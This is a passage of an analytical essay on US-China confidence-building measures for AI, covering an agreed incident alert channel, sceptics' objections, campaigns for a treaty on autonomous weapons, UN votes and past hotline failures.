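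Even the narrow programme leaves room for a firmer commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that each side could agree to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened, which is close to incident notification. In September, two months after they wrote, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and in November, by Bessent's account, on human involvement in major military decisions. The November understanding resembles the 2024 joint statement that MacCarthy and Schonander took as their model. The September channel goes somewhat beyond an exchange of technical practice, and it came sooner than their advice suggested it would.

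## The case that such measures fail between rivals

A sceptic would not be impressed by how quickly Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel. Governments may sign such agreements easily because the agreements require so little of them. Dodge (2026) examines a century of arms agreements in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. She finds that hostile states ignore agreements when they become inconvenient, while the United States follows them strictly. Most of her cases are treaties that limit weapons, and a state gives up far less by joining a hotline, but several of her arguments apply to both.

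### Whether good relations come first

Dodge argues that negotiating with an adversary does not by itself improve relations. Her foreword quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who used to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" If Gray was right, rivals can reach agreements only after their relations have improved and they no longer need the agreements.

The European record gives this view some support. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, finds that a political change preceded each main step. Before the Helsinki measures of 1975, NATO had accepted that defence and détente could go together, and West Germany had signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland renouncing force. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms opened the way for the Vienna agreement of 1990. Ge Jun, an officer and researcher in the Chinese army, reads the American-Soviet record similarly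 in *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War* (2016), and credits American sales of grain and drilling equipment in 1971 with helping to bring about the 1972 summit.

Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, takes the opposite view, that the measures "played an essential role" in improving East-West relations. Fisher sides with neither, because she thinks nobody has clearly established whether the measures changed how each bloc saw the other, helped along a change that had already begun, or made no difference.

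The order of events supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. The hotline followed a frightening confrontation, the Cuban missile crisis, rather than a thaw in relations. In late 1983 the talks on medium-range and long-range nuclear weapons both collapsed, leaving the Stockholm talks on notices and observers as the only active East-West arms control forum. European leaders kept the Stockholm talks going to save something of détente, and the talks produced the 1986 agreement. India and Pakistan have adopted modest measures without accepting each other's territorial claims. In a book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman offers another explanation, which is that a change of leader or unrest at home can create the uncertainty that makes adversaries willing to reach agreements.

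The sceptics seem right that these measures rarely turn enemies into friends. Desjardins, in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, warned that enthusiasts had oversold them, since they take as much painstaking negotiation as other remedies and can fail just as easily. But a measure can be useful without improving relations if it prevents one accident from becoming a fight. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, defends the proposed AI alerts on this ground in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, saying they require only that both sides admit to "shared vulnerabilities". Yu (2022) reports that scholars disagree on whether the Soviet precedent fits China and the United States at all, and that there is little Chinese research on how the Cold War measures worked day to day.

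### Messages that cost nothing

Suppose computers in one country attack a power grid in another, and the first country's government blames a runaway AI agent. A government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same. Economists call such a claim cheap talk because a liar can make it as easily as an honest government.

The message is informative only to the extent that attackers are less likely than innocent governments to send it. If the receiving government puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent before the message arrives, and every attacker would send it falsely while every innocent government would send it truthfully, the estimate stays at 20 per cent. If only half of attackers would send it, the estimate falls to about 11 per cent (0.1 divided by 0.9).

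Some attackers would hold back from sending a false notice because it draws attention to the attack and may include details that the other side can check, as the Soviet navy could check what Johnson said about his carriers. In *Confidence-building measures*, a Stanford thesis, Ling (2012) modeled notices between rivals and concluded that two familiar explanations of cooperation, shared goals and the wish to keep the other side's future cooperation, don't account for them. In his model, notices are possible and informative because of a trade-off between what a state could gain by exploiting them and the harm it would suffer from an accident.

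By that reasoning, some AI notices should work better than others. Neither government gains much from confusion over an agent that is attacking hospitals in both countries. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, made a similar point in Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, when he said that China's Communist Party does not want rogue agents in its water systems any more than Americans do. By contrast, a notice that an air defence system has failed would be valuable to a neighbour worried about stray missiles, but a rival could also use it to decide where to attack.

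### What openness gives away

A country that leads in a technology has more to reveal than one that follows, so equal openness may cost it more. The best theoretical support for this worry comes from Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, who ask when a promise not to arm can last. If the other side watches only with spies and satellites, and leaving aside the discount people put on future gains, the promise can last when

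(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the right-hand side is 3. Cheating is worthwhile when τ is 0.1, because the left-hand side is then 1.9, but not when τ is 0.3, which raises it to 3.7.

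Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, but they also learn other things, such as where a base is weak. If they learn enough, their own government may be tempted to break the deal and attack. A workable deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of openness does both. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons.

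History suggests that the weaker side can lose as much from openness as the leader. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal how weak its forces were, and a country that is behind in AI could have the same fear. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, thinks talks favour Washington. She argues in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that they give the United States "visibility into where China is going" and a chance to understand, and perhaps exploit, China's vulnerabilities. This argument may win over doubters in Washington, but it would also give a Chinese official a good reason to refuse talks.

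A better reply is that some measures need little openness. The most successful naval limits between the wars covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. An incident notice describes a single event and need not reveal how the model was built. The leader's worry is more serious for joint tests than for incident notices.

### Participation as a bargaining chip

A government can demand concessions for joining talks and can leave them to punish the other side. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. China cancelled maritime safety talks with the US military in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

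The AI talks look vulnerable to the same treatment. Wang Zhiyuan points out in a Huxiu commentary, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), that the two governments placed the talks within their trade consultation mechanism. The same announcement covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI talks would be easy to cancel in the next tariff dispute.

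Sceptics in each country also believe that their own side, or the side they identify with, conceded too much. Dodge complains that Moscow exploited the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by adding warheads while the treaty held back American defences. Ge complains that the Reagan administration stretched the same treaty to fit its own missile defence plans, and that Gorbachev later conceded so much that he weakened the Soviet Union. Since hardliners on both sides feel cheated by the treaty, it was probably not simply a case of one side cheating the other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) treats the search for advantage as one of three ordinary purposes of arms control negotiations, alongside disarmament and stability, and argues that Nixon's negotiators combined several of them in 1972.

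Washington and Moscow kept an emergency line open while their high-level military talks were frozen. A government can cancel a meeting as a public rebuke and lose little, but if it cuts an emergency line, it also loses its own warning. If that pattern holds, the regular AI dialogue is at greater risk than the alert channel.

### Safer, and therefore bolder

Measures that make close encounters safer may lead crews to risk more of them. If a communication channel halves the chance that a close encounter leads to fighting, and crews then allow themselves twice as many, the danger is as great as before. Chinese officials have long objected to safety rules for American patrols near their coast because they think the rules would encourage more patrols.

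The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is the best available test of whether such measures fail between rivals, and it suggests that they can work. American accounts describe fewer and milder incidents afterwards, and Ge, writing for a Chinese military journal, agrees, though he gives no figures. But a hotline, unlike that agreement, doesn't prohibit anything, so the case that such measures fail is stronger for hotlines.

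In September 2026 Trump agreed to the AI alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A sceptic could take this as a sign that alerts are already replacing limits, but Trump would presumably have wanted to preserve American leadership even without the alert system.

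### Doubts in Washington

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also want to stay ahead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in September, but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in November that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

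Critics in both parties fear that Trump will trade advanced chips for China's cooperation. The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026) reported that the Republican chair of the congressional committee on China warned him against concessions before the September summit and asked for tighter technology limits. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat on the House committee, led a letter opposing concessions on chip sales, according to Maui Now's *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America's AI advantage* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats also pressed him while the two presidents met. In November, Scissors and Wong's *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

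These critics object mainly to what Trump might give away, and one can oppose chip sales and still support safety talks. Seventeen senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on testing and using the most capable models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after the September talks that chip controls had not been on the agenda.

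The charge of copying is harder to separate from safety. On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three others took billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models. The agencies say the companies used networks of resellers to get round bans on Chinese customers, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

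If Beijing knew, Americans have less reason to believe what it tells them through a notification channel, and if it didn't, it may not know about its companies' accidents either. The quarrel also makes it harder for the engineers who would understand an incident to meet. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies had already refused to see visiting advisers to the US Congress in July. But the charge did not stop the governments from talking. Twelve days later, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents reached their understanding on military AI in November.

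### Doubts in Beijing

China's officials mainly ask for equal standing. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that relations should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". At the same briefing, a reporter suggested that the new dialogue was closer to the American model of AI governance. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel, though China would keep talking to Washington.

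*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a contradiction in American policy: Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while it treats Chinese AI itself as a threat and expands sanctions. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the centre where Sun works, suggests pausing new sanctions just before each round of talks. She also criticises her own government for calling for technical discussions without publicly setting out an agenda, which has left the United States to shape much of it.

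Wang is most concerned about who decides that an incident is serious. American accounts in September described the channel as limited to incidents that might gravely threaten national security, but the agreed text did not specify who would judge this. If one side writes the definition, he argues, it can use the line to press the other whenever it likes. Washington could, for example, demand an explanation for a Chinese company's failure and treat a similar American failure as a private business matter. Letting each government judge its own incidents would remove that fear but bring back the weakness of the nuclear accident convention, under which Russia could deny the ruthenium release of 2017. A jointly agreed list of examples would be fairer to both.

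### Which doubts evidence could settle

The concern that a government will suspend the channel when relations worsen is the easiest to test, because observers can see whether the channel keeps working through the next dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. If both militaries published counts of close encounters from before and after an agreement, researchers could also determine whether safety measures make governments bolder. To find out whether alerts carry information, researchers would need to know how the receiving government responded to each alert and whether the alert proved accurate, but governments may keep those records closed for decades. Researchers could use American companies' logs to measure how much copying took place, but the claim about Beijing's awareness depends on intelligence that the agencies may never publish.

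Whether such measures improve relations is harder to establish. The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers 303 treaties and organisations among rival states from 1945 to 2006, enough for statistical work, but its five-point scale rates how effective each measure ought to be, not what it achieved. Governments also choose when to sign, so calm after an agreement could result from the agreement or from whatever made them willing to sign. The disadvantage of openness is also hard to measure, because a country that catches up with its rival may have done so without learning anything from the talks.

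How much accident risk a country should accept to keep its lead is a political choice that no study can settle. Studies also can't settle what equal standing requires. The two governments would have to negotiate that, starting with the definition of a serious incident.

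## The case for binding rules on military AI

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that voluntary measures would be inadequate even if every government kept its word. A state could give notice of its exercises, answer the hotline and publish its testing methods, and still field a weapon that selects human targets by itself. Confidence-building measures would not change that weapon's legal status. Governments that dislike limits might also offer these measures as a substitute for them.

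UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many governments, led in 2026 by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, want binding rules. They are seeking rules on autonomous weapons rather than on military AI as a whole. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the UN's definition of these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition excludes software that sorts intelligence reports and most of what worries people about AI in nuclear warning.

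The case for binding rules looks stronger when one considers whom confidence-building measures protect. A hotline does little for civilians in a civil war, where both sides already know they are under attack. The ICRC also expects armed groups and criminal organisations to acquire autonomous weapons. Such groups don't exchange notices or sign treaties, so a treaty would have to reach them indirectly, by making the weapons scarcer.

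### What a treaty would forbid

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. States would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. Under such rules, an army might lawfully send a drone to hunt tanks in an empty valley for two hours, but not to hunt soldiers in a town for a week.

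Restrictions like these could also help a rival interpret what it sees. If a neighbour knew that the drone was confined to the valley, it could treat a drone outside the valley as a fault or a breach. But the laws of war don't usually require an army to publish its orders, so a treaty would have this effect only if it also required states to disclose such boundaries.

Russia's main legal objection is that the laws of war already govern these weapons. This is partly right, since existing law forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever weapon is used. The ICRC accepts that the law already restricts autonomous weapons but says it "does not provide all the answers". The claim that voluntary measures leave dangerous uses lawful is therefore too broad, because some of those uses are already unlawful. A treaty would add limits set in advance, so that a government could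 not buy an unpredictable weapon and leave lawyers to argue about each attack afterwards.

The ICRC's preferred precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had used such lasers widely. The United States, China and Russia all joined it, which they have not done for most later weapons treaties. But blinding lasers had a single, gruesome purpose, and generals could give them up without losing much. Autonomy, by contrast, can be added to almost any missile, boat or drone, and it is most useful where an enemy jams the radio link to a human operator.

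Autonomous weapons may also no longer be at an early stage. The ICRC's paper describes them as "already a reality" and their use as widespread, but Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported in August that the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed any use on the battlefield. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because some older air defences and mines also fire without a person choosing the target. If the ICRC's paper is right, the laser precedent is weaker than it looks, because states would be asking armies to give up weapons they already rely on.

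### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The treaty's supporters have worked mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 Guterres urged states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots recorded. By August 2026 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, were asking for less, saying in a joint statement that negotiations "must begin now", as reported in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

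An expert group had meanwhile spent three years working on its mandate, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments discuss the contents of a treaty without acknowledging that they were writing one. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from. A year later more than 70 countries supported this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text, which defines the weapons, as a first step towards treaty talks.

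The convention's parties met in Geneva in the third week of November to decide whether to take the next step. The seven states proposed to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the proposal. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his detail is hearsay because the last sessions were closed.

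Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening the main clauses were in square brackets, which diplomats use for words not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and Løvold says nobody seemed to know what one was. Overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still proposed to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By half past three both phrases had gone, and the conference had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

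The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write that instrument, and states will decide whether it should be binding only after the group has finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had put a treaty mandate out of reach. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate treaty mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged, in NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that it might be seen as falling short.

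As Thöni says, the group may now draft a text, and a draft is harder to ignore than a list of elements. But the deadline Guterres set has passed without a treaty or even an agreement to negotiate one. The mandate also does not set up any notices or alerts in the meantime. The United States, China and Russia could all accept it because it obliges them only to keep talking, and each keeps its veto.

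### Votes in New York

Decisions in the UN General Assembly need only a majority, so its votes give a better picture of how many governments want action, though they are not binding. According to the United Nations, the first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in committee in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with Russia against and China abstaining. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted another, by 164 to 6, which called for work on the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

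These totals have hardly moved in three years, and they probably can't rise much further. The governments outside the majority matter more than its size. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that in 2025 the United States joined Russia and Israel in voting no, while China, Poland and Türkiye abstained. Together, these countries build or buy a large share of the world's military drones.

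China is less opposed to binding rules than its abstention suggests, but its support for them is limited. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China backed the idea of dealing with fully autonomous weapons by law, then defined them so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon. A ban based on that definition would require China to give up almost nothing and would not cover most of the systems that worry the ICRC.

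A separate series of resolutions covers military AI in general. In 2024 a committee of the Assembly approved the first by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for it, but in 2025 voted against a similar text, which the Assembly adopted by 167 to 5. The 2025 resolution did little more than arrange three days of informal discussion in Geneva. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting, held in June 2026, as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Regular talks like these are a modest confidence-building measure, and the delegates Puscas consulted had rated military talks highly.

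American diplomats objected to where the discussion might lead. Their explanation, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, described "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology and American soldiers under central control. They also said that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. This objection is a problem for people who favour voluntary measures as well as for people who want a treaty, because a government that thinks talks lead to rules will not vote for them just because they are voluntary.

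The third resolution, also adopted in December 2025, concerned AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly demanded that states with nuclear weapons maintain "human control and oversight" over those systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, a much weaker majority than the other two resolutions received. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. The Assembly was demanding a limit, and the clause did not include any exchange of information.

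The three Western opponents had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, and the United States had affirmed the same principle with China in 2024. They may have disliked the resolution's wider language on disarmament, or its coverage of command and communications systems well beyond the decision to launch. The vote shows that a government can hold a policy and still oppose an Assembly resolution demanding it. Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that a government that refuses to make its policy binding may want to change it.

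### Declarations and summits

Other governments have tried voluntary texts outside the UN. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November, removing a promise of human control over nuclear decisions. States that endorse the declaration agree to test their systems, train operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, more than fifty states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Its one confidence-building measure is a promise by each state to publish appropriate information about how it carries out the declaration. The declaration sets no format or date for this, and each state decides what is appropriate.

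A series of summits on responsible military AI began at The Hague in the same week of February 2023. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported a call to action there that encouraged states to exchange good practice. At Seoul in September 2024, 61 states backed a more detailed blueprint, which repeated the principle of human control over nuclear decisions and encouraged confidence-building measures but did not create any. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. Russia took no part in either summit's text.

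Support fell sharply at A Coruña in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and that the United States and China declined. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and agreed to share information on their national oversight where security allowed. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. If so, the drop in support reflects the state of alliances in early 2026 more than countries' views on military AI.

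On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

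Of the multilateral texts, this call comes closest to an incident notification system because its signatories promise to share alerts. Unlike agreements between governments, it also includes three of the most important AI companies, and companies often learn of a failure first. OpenAI might alert the French or Canadian government even though the US government has made no promise to do so. But the call sets no notification threshold, so each signatory can decide that an incident was not serious. It also covers AI in general, so an army whose targeting software failed would have no clear duty to report the failure.

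| Text | What it offers as confidence-building | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Publishing information on how states apply it | Author | No | No |
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | Exchange of good practice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Encouragement of such measures | Yes | No | No |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Further exchanges of views | Against | Abstained | Against |
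| Resolution on military AI, 2025 | Informal talks | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | None in its main demand | Against | Not opposed | Against |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Sharing information on oversight | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Shared alerts on serious incidents | No | No | No |
| Weapons convention mandate, November 2026 | None beyond the talks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

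Guterres made a broader proposal on 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended. He called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The next day, according to the ICRC (2026), Spoljaric told the Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. Independent oversight would go well beyond confidence-building, and Guterres has not yet produced a text for governments to accept or reject.

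The prospects are poor in Washington, which rejected a UN "governance regime" over a three-day discussion. China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, so it is more likely to support the process, though not necessarily inspectors. Russia's insistence on consensus in Geneva suggests it would want a veto over anything that bound it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep to the date.

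### Rules without the strongest armies

Defenders of voluntary measures reply that a treaty is of limited use if the states most likely to build the weapons refuse to join. Their clearest example is the nuclear ban treaty. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties, but none of them had nuclear weapons. The 1997 landmine treaty achieved much more, though the United States, China and Russia did not join. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never given up its mines.

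A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same trouble. Poland has already abstained in a UN vote on the subject, and a country that expects to face Russian drones will not readily give up its own. But the landmine treaty led dozens of countries to destroy their stocks, and mines killed fewer people for many years. A treaty without the great powers might similarly keep autonomous weapons out of many smaller wars, though it would do much less to prevent an accidental clash between American and Chinese forces.

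Løvold concludes that states should now pursue binding rules outside the convention, where no single government has a veto, as supporters of the landmine treaty did. States would gain a clear text quickly but lose the slim chance that Russia and the United States might accept one. The choice depends partly on how likely that acceptance is. It seems unlikely before 2028 after the night in Geneva, but the same convention produced the blinding laser protocol under the same veto rule.

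Another reply is that confidence-building measures can make binding rules easier to agree on later. The European record supports this to some extent, since the voluntary notices of 1975 led to compulsory inspections eleven years later. Something similar has happened with autonomous weapons, which the expert group could agree on how to describe only because its mandate left the legal question open. A government could already use that description to announce a deployment of such weapons. Progress has still been slow. NPR quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, complaining that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

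The fear that voluntary measures will replace binding limits is harder to test. In Geneva the United States argued for voluntary norms over a treaty, as the treaty's supporters had predicted. But it had declined the voluntary declaration at A Coruña nine months earlier, and had voted against informal talks two months before that. If it were using voluntary commitments to avoid binding ones, it would have had good reason to support both. It seems to oppose a treaty because it wants to avoid constraints, and it would probably have voted the same way if there had been no voluntary measures. Russia is an even clearer case, since it opposed a treaty and endorsed none of the voluntary declarations.

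## Whether a hotline for AI incidents would be used

A treaty on autonomous weapons is at least two years away, and the United States and China might not join one. The two countries have already agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which commits them to much less than a treaty would. The channel will help only if officials send a warning in time and someone on the other side reads and acts on it. The older hotlines between Washington and Beijing give some reason to doubt that this would happen.

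### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and added the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a caller on the defence line must give 48 hours' notice to set up a conversation. By comparison, Soviet Premier Kosygin's message of 6 June 1967 reached President Johnson over the Washington-Moscow hotline in eight minutes.

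Karson and Koh, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, also list times when the lines failed. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, in what Washington called a targeting error. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Both times, China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline. China also left the defence line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 and again in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed American territory.

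In all four cases China had a public grievance against the United States, and taking a call might have looked like accepting an explanation before the leadership had decided how to respond. Nothing suggests the equipment was at fault. Karson and Koh note that China never formally suspended the defence line in 2022 or 2023, but didn't use it as part of a wider show of displeasure.

China has taken calls at other tense moments. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told the Senate in 2021 that he had spoken to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence showed that China feared an American attack. China had asked for the second call on 31 December, and it took place eight days later. China was worried then, whereas it was angry in 1999 and 2001, and an AI accident could produce either reaction. If software from an American company damaged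 Chinese hospitals, the situation would be more like 1999, and China might not answer an American official who called to explain.

A written notice would be more likely to be used than a telephone call. A call requires a senior person who is willing to talk, and in a crisis that willingness is itself a political signal. Only a duty officer has to read a notice, and the government can stay publicly angry while its engineers use the information. The American and Soviet risk reduction centres worked this way, exchanging messages in fixed formats without conversation. The word "hotline" is therefore a little misleading for AI incidents, and the failures of 1999 and 2001 are stronger evidence against a telephone line than against a message system.

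The two countries' naval consultations have a better record. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998, officers from both sides meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. China cancelled the talks in August 2022, and the two sides resumed them in April 2024. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a second IAPS paper, by Godek and Elmgren, takes these consultations as its model. It concludes that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something from attending. That seems right about meetings. But the consultations review past encounters, so their survival does not show whether anyone would answer a message about an encounter still under way.

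### The rocket of 1995

A warning can also arrive without reaching the people who need it. This happened on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was bigger than the rockets they usually launched there, and the Russian crews who saw it on radar thought an American submarine might have fired it. President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase through which a Russian president can authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

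On 21 December, five weeks before the launch, Norway's foreign ministry had written to neighbouring governments about it. The Russian government received the letter, but nobody passed it to the radar crews. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to a mistake, and some think later accounts made the episode sound worse than it was. But nobody disputes that the failure to pass on the notice happened inside the Russian government, with no ill will on either side.

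A notice about an AI incident would have to reach more organizations than Norway's letter did. The letter had to get from a foreign ministry to a radar station. A notice about a runaway AI agent might have to get from a foreign ministry to an internet regulator, then to the companies that run power grids or ports and the military units that watch for foreign attacks. The Russian crews could also follow the rocket's path on their screens, which gave them a second source of information. Engineers defending a network can sometimes make a similar check, for example by blocking the addresses named in a notice and seeing whether the intrusion stops, but they can't count on it.

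### Three years of talks about AI

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to open government talks on AI and to restore the military contacts that China had cut after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The United States and China held their first round of AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both called it "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*). They seem to have wanted different things from it. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised way to manage risks. China saw them more as a pillar of the wider relationship, rather like the earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's account of an August meeting between Wang Yi, its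 most senior diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, indicated that there would be a second round (Geopolitechs, 2024, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*).

The second round never took place. Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November, and Trump took office two months later. Xiao notes that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject. No public quarrel explains the gap, so the talks probably lapsed with the change of administration. An incident channel could also lapse without a dispute if the officials who knew how to use it left and nobody replaced them.

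Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". It also collects the views of Chinese scholars, several of whom wanted an incident channel. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning among the subjects suitable for cooperation, but said China would not accept risk assessments that the United States defined alone.

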